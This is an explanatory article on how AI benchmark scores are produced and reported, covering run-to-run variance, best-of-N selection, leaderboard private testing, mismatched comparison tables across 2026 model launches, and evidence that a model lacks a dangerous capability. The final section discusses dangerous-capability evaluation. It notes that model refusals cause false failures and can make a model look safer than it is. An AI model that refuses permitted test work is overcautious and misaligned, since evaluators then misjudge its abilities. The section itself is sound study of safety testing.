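total variance = variance from the choice of items + variance between attempts at the same item

NIST found a milder version of this contrast in real results. A group of language models averaged roughly 83% on both word problems about tables of penguins and questions about whether arguments were logically valid. Their results on a given question were more consistent for the penguin problems than for the logic questions, but varied more from one question to the next.

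Rerunning a test on the same items therefore measures only part of the error. For Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google averaged eight runs on the theory problems of the 2025 International Physics Olympiad. Averaging makes the score steadier, but the exam has only three such problems, and more runs can't show how the model would do on three others. Averaging has diminishing returns for the same reason. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, two attempts per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but further attempts can never cut it by more than two thirds in total.

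Averaging over repeated attempts helps comparisons between models more than it helps individual scores. Similar models tend to do badly on the same questions, so a paired comparison cancels much of the variance between questions, and most of the remaining variance usually comes from differences between attempts. On HumanEval's 164 questions, Wang estimates that a lead must be about 11 points to be significant with neither pairing nor averaging, 8 points with only one of them, and 2 to 4 points with both.

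An agent's score can vary a lot between runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two harnesses, at two temperature settings each, ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The gap between the best and worst of the ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points across the 12 combinations. The standard deviation, which measures how far runs typically fall from their average, had a median of 1.5 points. With that much variation, detecting a 2-point improvement reliably takes about nine runs of each model, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. The models were openly available and mostly scored well below the leaders, so other agents may vary by a different amount.

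Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model always choose its most probable next word, didn't remove the variation. Small rounding differences in the hardware can still change the choice between two words with nearly equal probabilities, and everything after that word may change with it. On one Django task, two runs of the same model were identical for 93 tokens before one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". They then searched for the code in different ways, and only one fixed the problem.

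A benchmark's total score can stay stable while individual results change, because some tasks go from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of AI agents that build websites, compared two setups that differed only after a failed first attempt. At temperature zero, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) still had different first results. On one project, the model's score fell from 30% to 0%. A claim about a small category within a benchmark, such as one programming language, therefore needs its own margin of error.

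### Memory and time limits

Repeated runs on the same computers also can't reveal an error that the computers cause every time. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system shut down an attempt the moment it exceeded that amount, while the leaderboard's system allowed brief excesses.

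Anthropic then ran the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six resource settings, from strictly enforced limits to no limits. The model scored 6 points higher with no limits than with strict ones, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large less than 1% of the time.

Most of the gain came above three times the recommended resources, where extra memory let the model use methods that had been impossible. Up to that point, extra resources reduced crashes but hardly changed the score, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of standard tools, which exhausts a small memory before they write any solution code. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and succeed with a small or large memory limit. The limit therefore affects which model looks better.

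The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points. Anthropic found that time limits can matter too. It also noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, probably because its servers respond more slowly when busy, though it didn't measure this. Confidence intervals don't include these systematic shifts, which Jo and Wilson distinguish from random error. Anthropic advises skepticism about leads of less than 3 points on agent benchmarks unless the setups are documented and matched.

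### Why the highest score is too high

Suppose a company tests a model at six effort levels that are in fact equally good, and chance gives each score a standard deviation of 2 points. The average of the six scores has no bias, but the highest is likely to come from a lucky run. For a bell curve, the expected excess depends only on the number of runs and their spread:

| Equal runs to choose from | Expected excess of the best, in standard deviations | With a standard deviation of 2 points |
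|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 points |
| 6 | 1.27 | 2.5 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.0 points |

If one company reports the best of six runs and an equally good rival reports its only run, each of the seven runs is equally likely to be the highest, so the first company will appear to win six times out of seven. If both companies report the best of six, the bias cancels out of the comparison on average, but both scores are still too high.

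Bjarnason and colleagues found the same effect when they ran Qwen3-32B ten times in one harness. The model averaged 23.9%, and its best run reached 26.4%. Publishing only that run would have overstated the model's average by 2.5 points. Running the best-scoring setup again and reporting the new score corrects for this, because the luck of the first run doesn't carry over.

Reporting only a model's best score also hides unreliability. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use business software, a Claude Opus model and a Qwen model both scored 0.80 in their best runs, but the Qwen model did not reproduce that score in its other runs.

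### "The maximum at any effort"

OpenAI states below the results table for Astra that "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort." The 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, for example, was the best of six single runs, one at each effort level. The table doesn't identify the effort level behind each score, so readers can't tell how much of a score is due to selection.

The bias is probably small where effort makes a large difference to the score, because chance is then unlikely to decide which level scores highest. It is also small if OpenAI averaged many runs at each level. It matters most for close results such as those on GPQA Diamond. If six levels were equally good there and each score had a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest score would be about 1.3 points too high on average, which is more than Astra's lead over Gemini 3.8 Flash. The comparison with Sol is safer because OpenAI presumably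 chose Sol's scores in the same way.

Taking the maximum separately for each benchmark also means that the scores in Astra's column may come from different effort levels, so a customer who sets Astra to one level may not get all of them. Google's methodology for Gemini 3 Deep Think uses each rival's highest available reasoning setting by default, so the choice of setting doesn't depend on which run happened to score highest.

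Reporting a maximum is legitimate when the claim is about what a model can do at its best and the company says how many settings and runs it chose from. It suits tests for dangerous abilities, where underestimating the model is worse than overestimating it. A single success can also be enough if luck can't explain it. Wang gives the example of a model that solves an important open problem, where nobody would object that the sample size is one. For a claim about typical performance, or about which of two close models is better, a company should choose the setting in advance or rerun the winner.

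### Private tests on a public leaderboard

A developer can also choose among versions of a model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard on which Meta had entered its experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick. The site, now called Arena, calculates scores from users' votes, adjusting for the strength of each opponent. A 100-point lead over another model means winning about 64% of the votes between the two.

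The researchers found that companies could test several unreleased versions of a model under anonymous names and publish only the score of the one they released. They counted 27 such versions from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories between January and March 2025. Meta's total rises to 43 with its entries on a separate leaderboard for images. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, a competing developer with its own models on the leaderboard.

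In a test of the effect of choosing the best result, two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1052 and 1069, with four models from other developers ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals of roughly ±20 points, so their scores were consistent. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a difference due to chance can still move a model up four places if its developer is allowed to publish the higher score.

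The size of the advantage is harder to establish. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper gives conflicting results, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in a summary and about 50 points from 20 versions in the main text. Arena objected that the researchers had arbitrarily chosen the spread of the simulated scores, which determined the result. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 100 points from 10 versions implies a standard deviation of about 65 points, and a gain of 50 points from 20 versions implies about 27. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which would fade as new votes came in.

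The two sides were partly measuring different things. Arena's 11 points are the effect of luck alone, which is a minor distortion for models far apart in the ranking but can decide the order of close ones. If the versions really differ, the developer also gains by finding the one voters like best. Arena considers this good because a benchmark should help people find the best model. Singh and colleagues object that the winner may suit Arena's voters without being better at other work, and that developers who test fewer versions are at a disadvantage.

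The researchers asked Arena to publish every score, including those of versions that developers withdraw, and to limit private testing to, for example, three versions at a time. Arena instead promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, it would label the score "provisional" until it had collected 2,000 new votes after release. If Arena pooled those votes with 3,000 earlier ones, an initial 11-point bias would still be almost 7 points when it removed the label.

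Arena's policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated on April 30, 2026, applies the label more widely. Any model tested anonymously before release now has a "preliminary" score until it has received "enough" new votes, a number the policy doesn't specify. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models and won't stop testing a publicly available model before releasing its score. Developers may still test multiple unreleased versions, receive the results privately and withdraw any version. The policy sets no fixed limit on the number of versions and doesn't require anyone to disclose it, so leaderboard readers still can't tell how many a developer chose from.

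## Comparison tables and claims of being the best

The table in a launch announcement usually has one column for the new model and several for its rivals. The developer often runs only its own models and copies the other scores from rivals' announcements or public leaderboards, although the table looks like the record of a single experiment. A claim to be the best then rests partly on scores the developer did not measure.

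### Four launches in one week

In the first days of September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI called Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Google wrote in *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* that its model "outperforms most larger frontier models" on DeepSWE v1.1, a set of 113 long programming tasks. Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, was more modest, calling Muse Spark "very competitive with frontier models" (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues*, 2026).

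All four companies published a DeepSWE score: 67.4% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, 73.7% for Gemini, 74.1% for Astra and 75.4% for Meta's Muse Spark. Marie warns that these scores don't come from one controlled experiment, though a reader might conclude from them that Meta had the best coding agent and that Anthropic was far behind.

The companies differ in how they explain where rivals' scores come from:

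| Release | General rule for rivals' scores | Source on DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Rivals' publications or public leaderboards, with some reruns by Anthropic | The system card gives no rivals' scores |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Rivals' own figures unless noted | Leaderboard run by the company Datacurve |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta's own runs, official leaderboards or rivals' figures | Datacurve's leaderboard |
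| GPT-6 Astra | None stated, but footnotes explain some rows | Not stated, but the score for Fable 5.1 matches Anthropic's |

The scores in a single row can come from several sources. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 scientific computing tasks, OpenAI's table gives 64.6% for Astra, which OpenAI ran itself. The 52.6% for Fable 5.1 matches the result Anthropic got from ten trials per task. The 30.0% for Claude Opus 5 matches the official leaderboard, where Terminal-Bench used three trials per task. Anthropic's own run of Opus 5 gave 29.0%, so mixing sources makes little difference here, and a one-point difference is too small to explain Astra's 12-point lead over Fable 5.1.

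Writers can easily lose track of where a score came from. Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026) corrects its first version, which had described Meta's own DeepSWE run as a leaderboard result. On September 4, Muse Spark was not on Datacurve's leaderboard, where Gemini 3.8 Flash and Opus 5 shared first place with 74%.

### Several scores for Claude Opus 5

Opus 5, which Anthropic had released in July, appears in all four companies' comparisons. On OSWorld 2.0, its score depends on who reports it:

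| Reported by | Score | Tasks and grading |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July | 70.6% | An earlier release of the tasks |
| Anthropic, September | 75.4% | The August release, with later fixes by the benchmark's creators and by Anthropic |
| Google | 75.4% | Copied from Anthropic's September announcement |
| OpenAI | 70.2% | The benchmark creators' own run on the tasks that work offline |
| Meta | 68.3% | Unclear |

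OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks in which an agent operates a Linux desktop through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Each task has weighted checkpoints, and these scores give partial credit for the checkpoints an agent reaches. The 70.6% was almost certainly a partial-credit score, although in July Anthropic described it as a "first-attempt success rate", which sounds like the share of tasks finished. In September, Anthropic also reported that Opus 5 completed every checkpoint on only 39.6% of tasks.

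Anthropic explains most of the rise from 70.6% to 75.4%. The benchmark's creators had revised the tasks, and Anthropic also fixed problems in the setup and grading scripts, which it reported to the creators. It retested Opus 5 and Fable 5 under the new conditions and warned that the results were not comparable with those from earlier releases. The three Claude columns are therefore a controlled comparison of the models.

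The fixes may well make the test more accurate, but a company that looks for faults by reading its own models' failures will mostly find faults that lowered its own models' scores. OpenAI declined to use the modified version and said so in a footnote. The 5.2-point gap between its score and Anthropic's comes partly from Anthropic's fixes and partly from the missing online tasks, and the published scores don't show how much each contributed.

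Which model ranks first depends on the source used for Opus 5's score. Astra scored 72.6% on the offline tasks, 2.4 points ahead of Opus 5 in OpenAI's table. If OpenAI had used the 75.4% score for Opus 5, as Google did, Opus 5 would have appeared 2.8 points ahead.

Meta's 68.3% is harder to trace. According to Tenten, Meta's rule was to use the highest comparable result it could find for each rival. Both of Anthropic's figures were higher, so Meta must have considered them not comparable, or missed the September one, which appeared a day before Meta's launch. Opus 5 still beat Muse Spark in that row, even with the lower figure.

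The gap is much larger on AutomationBench, a test of office workflows from the software company Zapier. Anthropic and OpenAI give Opus 5 a score of 26.9%, while Meta gives it 50.3%. Anthropic took its figure from Zapier's official leaderboard (*AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*), which uses private tasks and where an agent passes a task only if it meets every requirement. Zapier also offers 600 public tasks for research, but the private ones received "additional hardening", according to *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026). If Meta used the public tasks, its scores would be higher for every model.

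A different scoring method could also explain the gap. An agent that meets nine of a task's ten requirements scores zero under Zapier's method and 90% with partial credit. Artificial Analysis (2026) runs a version of the test on Zapier's private tasks and reports the share of objectives that a model meets without breaking any required rules. Claude Fable 5 scored 48.6% on that version and about 17% on Zapier's leaderboard. The scoring method probably accounts for most of that difference, though the two versions may differ in other ways.

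Meta's scores near 50% fit either explanation, or both. Opus 5 beats GPT-5.6 Sol in both sets of figures, by 7.3 points in Anthropic's table and 3.6 in Meta's. Comparing scores across tables can mislead. Muse Spark's 49.4% in Meta's table and Astra's 41.4% in OpenAI's almost certainly measure different things, so the higher score doesn't show that Muse Spark is better.

### A tuned model against copied scores

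Marie does not object to copying a published score if the developer names the source and the test is the same. He worries that the developer may run the new model with carefully chosen settings, the newest harness and the highest reasoning effort, while listing older or lower-effort results for its rivals.

The clearest example involves FrontierCode, which fails a solution if it changes files outside the task. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 made more of these changes at high effort, and that an instruction to be brief reduced them. It still reported scores without the instruction, in keeping with the official test. OpenAI gave Astra an instruction that included "Avoid unrelated cleanup and unnecessary complexity". OpenAI's table then showed Astra at 53.3% and Fable 5.1 at 50.9% on the main set of tasks.

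OpenAI says that it didn't optimize the instruction for the test and that Codex, its coding product, includes a similar one. Astra's score may therefore be a good guide for Codex users. But the 2.4-point lead over Fable 5.1 could come entirely from the instruction.

Meta had a different advantage in running Muse Spark at maximum effort, a setting customers couldn't yet use because Meta was still testing it for safety. Meta also cautioned that its settings for other companies' models were "best-effort".

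Differences in conditions can work against the new model too. On Toolathlon, a test of 108 office and data tasks, Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 with safeguards on and the older Claude models in the comparison with safeguards off. Fable 5.1 scored 77.8% and Opus 5 scored 80.6%. The safeguards interrupted 15 of Fable 5.1's 324 attempts, and Anthropic counted four of these as failures.

### Which rows, which rivals and which chart

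The summary table in Anthropic's system card starts with SWE-bench Pro, where Fable 5.1 scored 81.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64.6%. OpenAI's table leaves out this benchmark, which OpenAI had stopped recommending in July because of its broken tasks. That was a good reason to drop it, but doing so also removed a comparison that OpenAI's previous model lost by a wide margin.

Anthropic's table omits DeepSWE and FrontierCode, two tests on which Fable 5.1 scored below its predecessor, although later sections of the card discuss those results. The table does include other tests on which another model beat Fable 5.1. OpenAI's table likewise includes Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions, on which Astra scored 57.2%, well below Fable 5.1's 65.0%.

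Google's praise for Gemini's coding would be harder to support with a different row of the comparison table. Gemini 3.8 Flash was level with Opus 5 on DeepSWE but scored only 19.1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Opus 5 scored more than 50%. The text of the announcement mentions only DeepSWE, but Google evidently didn't hide the Terminal-Bench result, since its methodology page gives a source for its scores on that benchmark.

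A claim of being the best also depends on which rivals are in the table. Gemini came first in eight of the 14 rows in Google's table, according to Vellum's *Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained*. The table compared it with Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, two versions of GPT-5.6 and the previous Gemini. Meta compared its model with GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, according to IntuitionLabs. Neither company included Fable 5.1 or Astra, which is understandable for launches in the same week, but readers should not assume that "frontier models" includes them.

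A chart can make a small difference look large. If a bar chart of the four DeepSWE scores had a vertical axis starting at 60%, the bar for Muse Spark (75.4%) would be about twice as tall as the bar for Fable 5.1 (67.4%). Anthropic warns about this effect under one set of charts in its card.

Developers also plot scores against cost, which can change which model ranks first. On CursorBench, a coding test run by the company Cursor, Fable 5.1 scored 68.0% at medium effort for $3.53 per task, while Sol scored 67.2% at maximum effort for $5.69. Such a chart is more useful to a buyer than a bar chart of the two scores. However, a model that leads at one price may not lead at another, so any claim that a model leads based on the chart should state the price.

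### Copying scores or running every model again

Developers have sensible reasons to copy rivals' published scores. Agent benchmarks are expensive to run, and a model's own developer usually knows best how to set it up. Copying also avoids the suspicion that a company gave a rival's model poor settings. Google DeepMind took this approach in its *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation*, running rival models itself only where it found no published score, as on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

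Copying a score also copies its mistakes. In June 2026, Anthropic corrected its description of how it had graded Fable 5 on BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, because the description included a change that was not used in the published runs. Leaderboards have faults too. Anthropic's Toolathlon scores for two older Claude models were about three points higher than the leaderboard's. Anthropic traced the difference to attempts in which the official harness had produced nothing, which the leaderboard counted as failures by the model.

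Running every model again removes such differences, at least in principle. OpenAI did this on HealthBench Professional, a test of 525 conversations written by physicians, and its results can be compared with Anthropic's:

| Model | Tested by OpenAI | Tested by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.4% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9% | 63.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.1% | 62.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.4% | 59.8% |

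OpenAI used GPT-5.4 to grade the answers and Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.8, which may be why Anthropic's scores are 2.4 to 4.0 points higher. If OpenAI had copied Anthropic's scores, Astra's lead over Fable 5 would have shrunk from 2.5 points to 0.1. The rerun gives a fairer comparison, but GPT-5.4 is from OpenAI's own family of models and might score answers like its own more highly.

A developer can do a smaller check by rerunning just one model that already has a public score. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic measured 52.3% for Opus 5, and the public leaderboard lists 51.8%. The close match is evidence that Anthropic's setup resembles the leaderboard's, so it was reasonable for Anthropic to copy the leaderboard's 37.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the two scores had been far apart, Anthropic would have known not to mix the sources.

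### Are the rankings more reliable than the scores?

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). He considers them deeply flawed and has studied why they led to progress anyway. One reason he gives is that a benchmark can rank models correctly even when its scores are wrong.

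In 2019, researchers built a new test set for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images, but their ranking hardly changed. Researchers who had used the original test to choose between two methods had therefore mostly chosen the better one, but the accuracies they reported didn't hold for new images.

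Hardt thinks language models are harder to compare because developers prepare them for particular kinds of test to different degrees, so a higher rank may only reflect more preparation. He and his colleagues have proposed training every model on the same practice material before testing it. That works for openly available models, but outsiders often can't retrain the commercial models in launch tables.

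The September documents partly support him. The three Claude models rank in the same order on HealthBench Professional whether OpenAI or Anthropic ran the test. Anthropic also cites the DRACO paper, which introduced a test of research reports and found that changing the AI grader moved scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the order of the systems.

Rankings are less stable when the conditions of the test change. On GDP.pdf, which asks questions about 100 professional documents, Anthropic tested the same three models with and without tools:

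| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.4% | 85.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.4% | 85.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 82.7% | 87.1% |

The order reverses completely. The gaps are small, so chance may have contributed, but the choice of harness also changed which model came first on ARC-AGI-3.

Hardt's argument also assumes that every model took the same test. An error that lowers all the scores does not change the models' order, but an error that affects only the copied scores can. This is why Opus 5 can rank above or below Astra on OSWorld 2.0. A ranking on Datacurve's leaderboard, where all models use the same harness, therefore deserves more trust than one a reader assembles from four announcements. Even on that leaderboard, the leaders' scores were too close on September 4 for their order to mean much.

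### Independent testers and combined scores

Independent testers can run many companies' models in one harness and have less interest in who wins. Their results are sometimes much lower than the developer's. IntuitionLabs reports that Vals AI measured 81.3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash on Terminal-Bench 2.1, while Google's figures ranged from 89.4% to 90.8%. The two may have used different harnesses, so the gap doesn't prove that Google's scores are wrong, but it shows how much a buyer's results could differ from the advertised ones.

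Independent scores should also be dated. Artificial Analysis runs GDPval-AA, which rates models by comparing their work in pairs without revealing which model produced which piece. Opus 5 was rated 1861 in July and 1824 in September. The ratings depend on which other models are compared, so the drop doesn't mean that Opus 5 got worse. But someone who compared Fable 5.1's September rating of 1853 with Opus 5's July rating would wrongly conclude that Fable 5.1 was the weaker model.

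Some testers combine many benchmarks into one index, and the result depends on how they weight each benchmark. Suppose model A scores 90 on coding and 50 on office work, and model B scores 70 and 72. With equal weights, B wins by 71 to 70. If coding counts double, A wins by about 77 to 71. Neither index shows that B is far better for a company that only wants help with office work.

In OpenAI's table, Astra scored 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.9, which suggests that they are nearly equal. On AutomationBench, however, Astra scored 41.4% and Sol scored 18.1%. Astra ranks fourth on the index among the six models in the table, behind Fable 5.1 (65.7), Opus 5 (63.1) and Fable 5 (62.1). These results show that OpenAI's claim to have "the world's most intelligent" model depends on which tests one counts. The ranking doesn't refute the claim, because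 a different mixture of tests might favor Astra.

Indexes also change over time. The figures in OpenAI's table come from version 4.1.1, and Artificial Analysis has since introduced version 5.0.2, which combines nine tests. In Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3 (Max)*, Meta's model scores 36, below the median of 38 for comparable models. That page dates from after Meta had released a successor, so the score probably uses the newer scale and can't be compared with Gemini's 58.7 in OpenAI's table. Still, the below-median result usefully qualifies Muse Spark's first place on DeepSWE.

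Another problem is that few models have been run on all the same benchmarks. Epoch AI's index treats each benchmark somewhat like an item in item response theory, with its own difficulty, and estimates a model's overall ability from whatever results exist. Epoch AI also shows the individual scores and marks the missing ones. Its page for Gemini 3.5 Flash says the model ranked 9th of 188 at release in May 2026 and later ranked 44th of 242, tied with eight others. Few launch announcements show as clearly how quickly a rank becomes outdated or how many models share it.

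### What "state of the art" leaves out

"State of the art" ordinarily means the best result so far, but launch announcements often use it to mean the best result among the models in their table. OpenAI called Astra "the world's best computer use model", but the three computer-use rows in its table have no score for Fable 5.1, Anthropic's newest model. Anthropic had reported 77.9% for Fable 5.1 on its own modified version of OSWorld 2.0, and OpenAI was right not to treat that score as comparable with Astra's 72.6%. OpenAI therefore had evidence that Astra beat Opus 5, but none that it beat Fable 5.1.

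A claim that a model is the best should also specify whether the comparison includes models with restricted access. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Astra scored 57.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, but Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offers only to vetted users, scored 60.9%. Astra therefore ranked first only among generally available models, and its lead was small enough to be due to chance.

A lead on particular tests doesn't establish a lead in a whole field. OpenAI called Astra "the best model for software engineering to date". Astra came first in three of the six coding rows in OpenAI's table, and one of those was an internal test that outsiders can't check. It trailed Fable 5 on both versions of FrontierCode, even with the added instruction, and both Fable 5 and Opus 5 on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents. Astra ranked first on DeepSWE, 0.3 points ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash, only because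 the table omitted Muse Spark.

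## Low scores and the claim that a model cannot do something

Launch announcements mostly claim abilities, while safety reports often have to claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability or falls below a danger threshold. Developers use these claims of inability to decide which safeguards a model needs, so a mistaken one can do more harm than an inflated coding score.

A success is stronger evidence about a model's ability than a failure. If a model breaks into a test network even once without leaked answers or human help, it can break into that network with the tools it was given, and no later failure changes this. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the evaluator may have given it a poor prompt, the wrong tools or too little time. A claim that the model cannot do the task covers every setup that anyone could realistically build, and an evaluator can try only a few of them.

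A failure is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability when the test rarely misses that ability. Suppose an evaluator initially gives a model a 50% chance of having an ability, and a model without it always fails. If the setup is poor and a model with the ability would still fail 60% of the time, a failure raises the probability that the model lacks the ability from 50% to only 62.5%. If a model with the ability would fail just 10% of the time, a failure raises that probability to about 91%.

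*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judged AI tests "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability".

### Getting a model's best performance

Evaluators call the work of getting a model's best performance elicitation. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, collected examples of how much it can matter in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025):

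| Test | Lower result | Higher result | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 on part of RE-Bench, a test of AI research | 0.21 (Anthropic) | 0.51 (METR) | The two testers' setups |
| A set of cybersecurity tests used by Meta | 5% | 100% | Other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation |
| Google DeepMind's only test of AI research | About 0.15 | About 0.72 | DeepMind gave the model several attempts instead of one |

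On the RE-Bench tasks, Anthropic's next model, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24, which was 0.03 higher than the older model in Anthropic's setup. METR's score for the older model had been 0.30 higher than Anthropic's. Anthropic cautioned that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman assumes that weaker elicitation explains the gap, but he says there may be a good reason for it and calls his examples cherry-picked.

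Elicitation starts with the prompt and the tools. A model that doesn't know the required format can solve a task and get no credit, and a model that can't run code can't test an attack it has written. The evaluator also decides how long the model may work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) that the model was still improving at 100 million tokens, the highest limit AISI tried. A test with a much lower limit would have understated what a patient attacker could achieve with the model.

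One failed attempt is rarely enough to show that a model cannot do a task. A model that succeeds 10% of the time will usually fail a single attempt, but it has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Even ten failures in a row don't prove that a model cannot do the task, because a model with a 26% success rate would produce them about 5% of the time. According to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026), AISI reported in May 2026 that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed a simulated attack called Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. No model had completed it before. At that rate, a tester who ran the new version only once would have had a 70% chance of recording a failure.

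Whether to count the best of a model's several attempts depends on the danger in question. A researcher can often generate ten solutions and keep the one that works, but this isn't possible for someone who needs scarce materials for every attempt or who will set off an alarm by failing.

Refusals also cause false failures. They lower a model's score on public benchmarks, as they did for Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, and they make a model look safer than it is on tests of dangerous knowledge. For those tests, developers therefore use a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse. They then have to check that it is as capable as the version they plan to release.

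An evaluator can also fine-tune the model by training it further on similar tasks. This matters most if attackers could do the same because the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or someone might steal them. Anthropic conceded in June 2026 that a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unprotected biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights.

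Readers can't tell from a score alone why a model failed, so someone has to read the transcripts. Anthropic found a few tool errors that had affected its earlier tests of Claude Opus 4.8, but correcting them changed the scores only slightly. On a long virology task, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, just below the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable and below the 0.81 of an older model. Its answers were shorter and skipped small steps that earn points under the grading rules. Anthropic concluded that the lower score was not evidence of a real decline in dangerous ability.

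An evaluator still needs to leave a margin for later improvements. Users may build a better harness after release, as they did for the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, where Claude models went from very low scores to nearly perfect ones. A developer can allow for this by setting its warning level well below the level it considers dangerous, but the size of the margin is hard to choose. According to The Decoder, AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 that they were doubling every 4.7 months. Those rates imply 2.8-fold and 5.9-fold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend. These rates describe progress from one model to the next, so they mainly show how soon a developer has to repeat the test.

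How much elicitation is enough depends on who might misuse the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of companies' safety policies, assesses whether a company has shown that its testers try as hard as potential attackers would. The review gave one policy only half marks because it listed prompting, fine-tuning and tools but didn't connect these methods to what an attacker could do.

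### Running out of hard tasks

The claim that a model cannot do something is easiest to defend when the model performs well below the level considered dangerous. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved, and METR could not set an upper bound without harder tasks.

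METR nevertheless judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to "fully and reliably automate R&D" on leading projects lasting several weeks. It had seen the model misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success in an open-ended research task. The results also fitted the existing trend, and a small amount of information from Anthropic supported the same conclusion. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on judgment about the model's weaknesses because the scores alone could no longer show whether the model had this ability.

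METR's next assessments relied more on the developer. For Mythos 5.1, METR mainly used information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR had ten business days of access and ran only a few tests of its own. For Mythos 5.2, METR wrote that it was "uncertain" but thought full automation of AI research and development unlikely. Anthropic could review and edit the summaries of both assessments before METR approved the final text. The claim that "METR found that the model can't automate AI research" would leave out METR's uncertainty and the fact that most of the evidence came from Anthropic.

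### From a biology score to a safety conclusion

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 contains a more detailed claim that a model cannot do something. The company concluded that the model doesn't reach its CB-2 threshold, which concerns new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches this threshold if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the world's few leading specialists.

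Anthropic worked with Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, on a task that uses unpublished RNA sequences. The model receives measurements for some sequences, predicts the values of others and designs new sequences that should score highly. It isn't told what the measurements represent. Mythos 5.1 made eight attempts, each with two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens.

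Dyno had given the same task to 57 people since 2018, telling them to spend no more than two to three hours on it. Anthropic says they came from the leading edge of the American job market for machine learning in biology. Mythos 5.1's predictions scored above the 90th percentile of this group, and one of its attempts beat the best person. The comparison is good by the standards of AI testing, because the time limits are similar and the grading rules are the same. However, people tested in 2018 presumably had weaker software than the model, and the group may not include any of the rare people the threshold refers to.

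Anthropic had defined two levels of "notable capability" in advance. The lower was an average score above the 75th percentile of the participants, and the higher was an average score above the best participant. The model passed the lower level. It also passed a similar threshold on a second task, predicting whether altered virus shells would assemble correctly. Anthropic calls both tasks "necessary but insufficient" indicators of the dangerous ability.

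A test of a skill that a capability requires can rule out the capability only if the model fails the test. Anthropic used this reasoning in 2025 for a set of hacking challenges, arguing that a model without the skills they tested was unlikely to conduct attacks alone or to help experts much. The model passed the biology tests in 2026, so the automated scores could no longer support the claim that it lacked the capability, and the conclusion had to come from evaluations by people.

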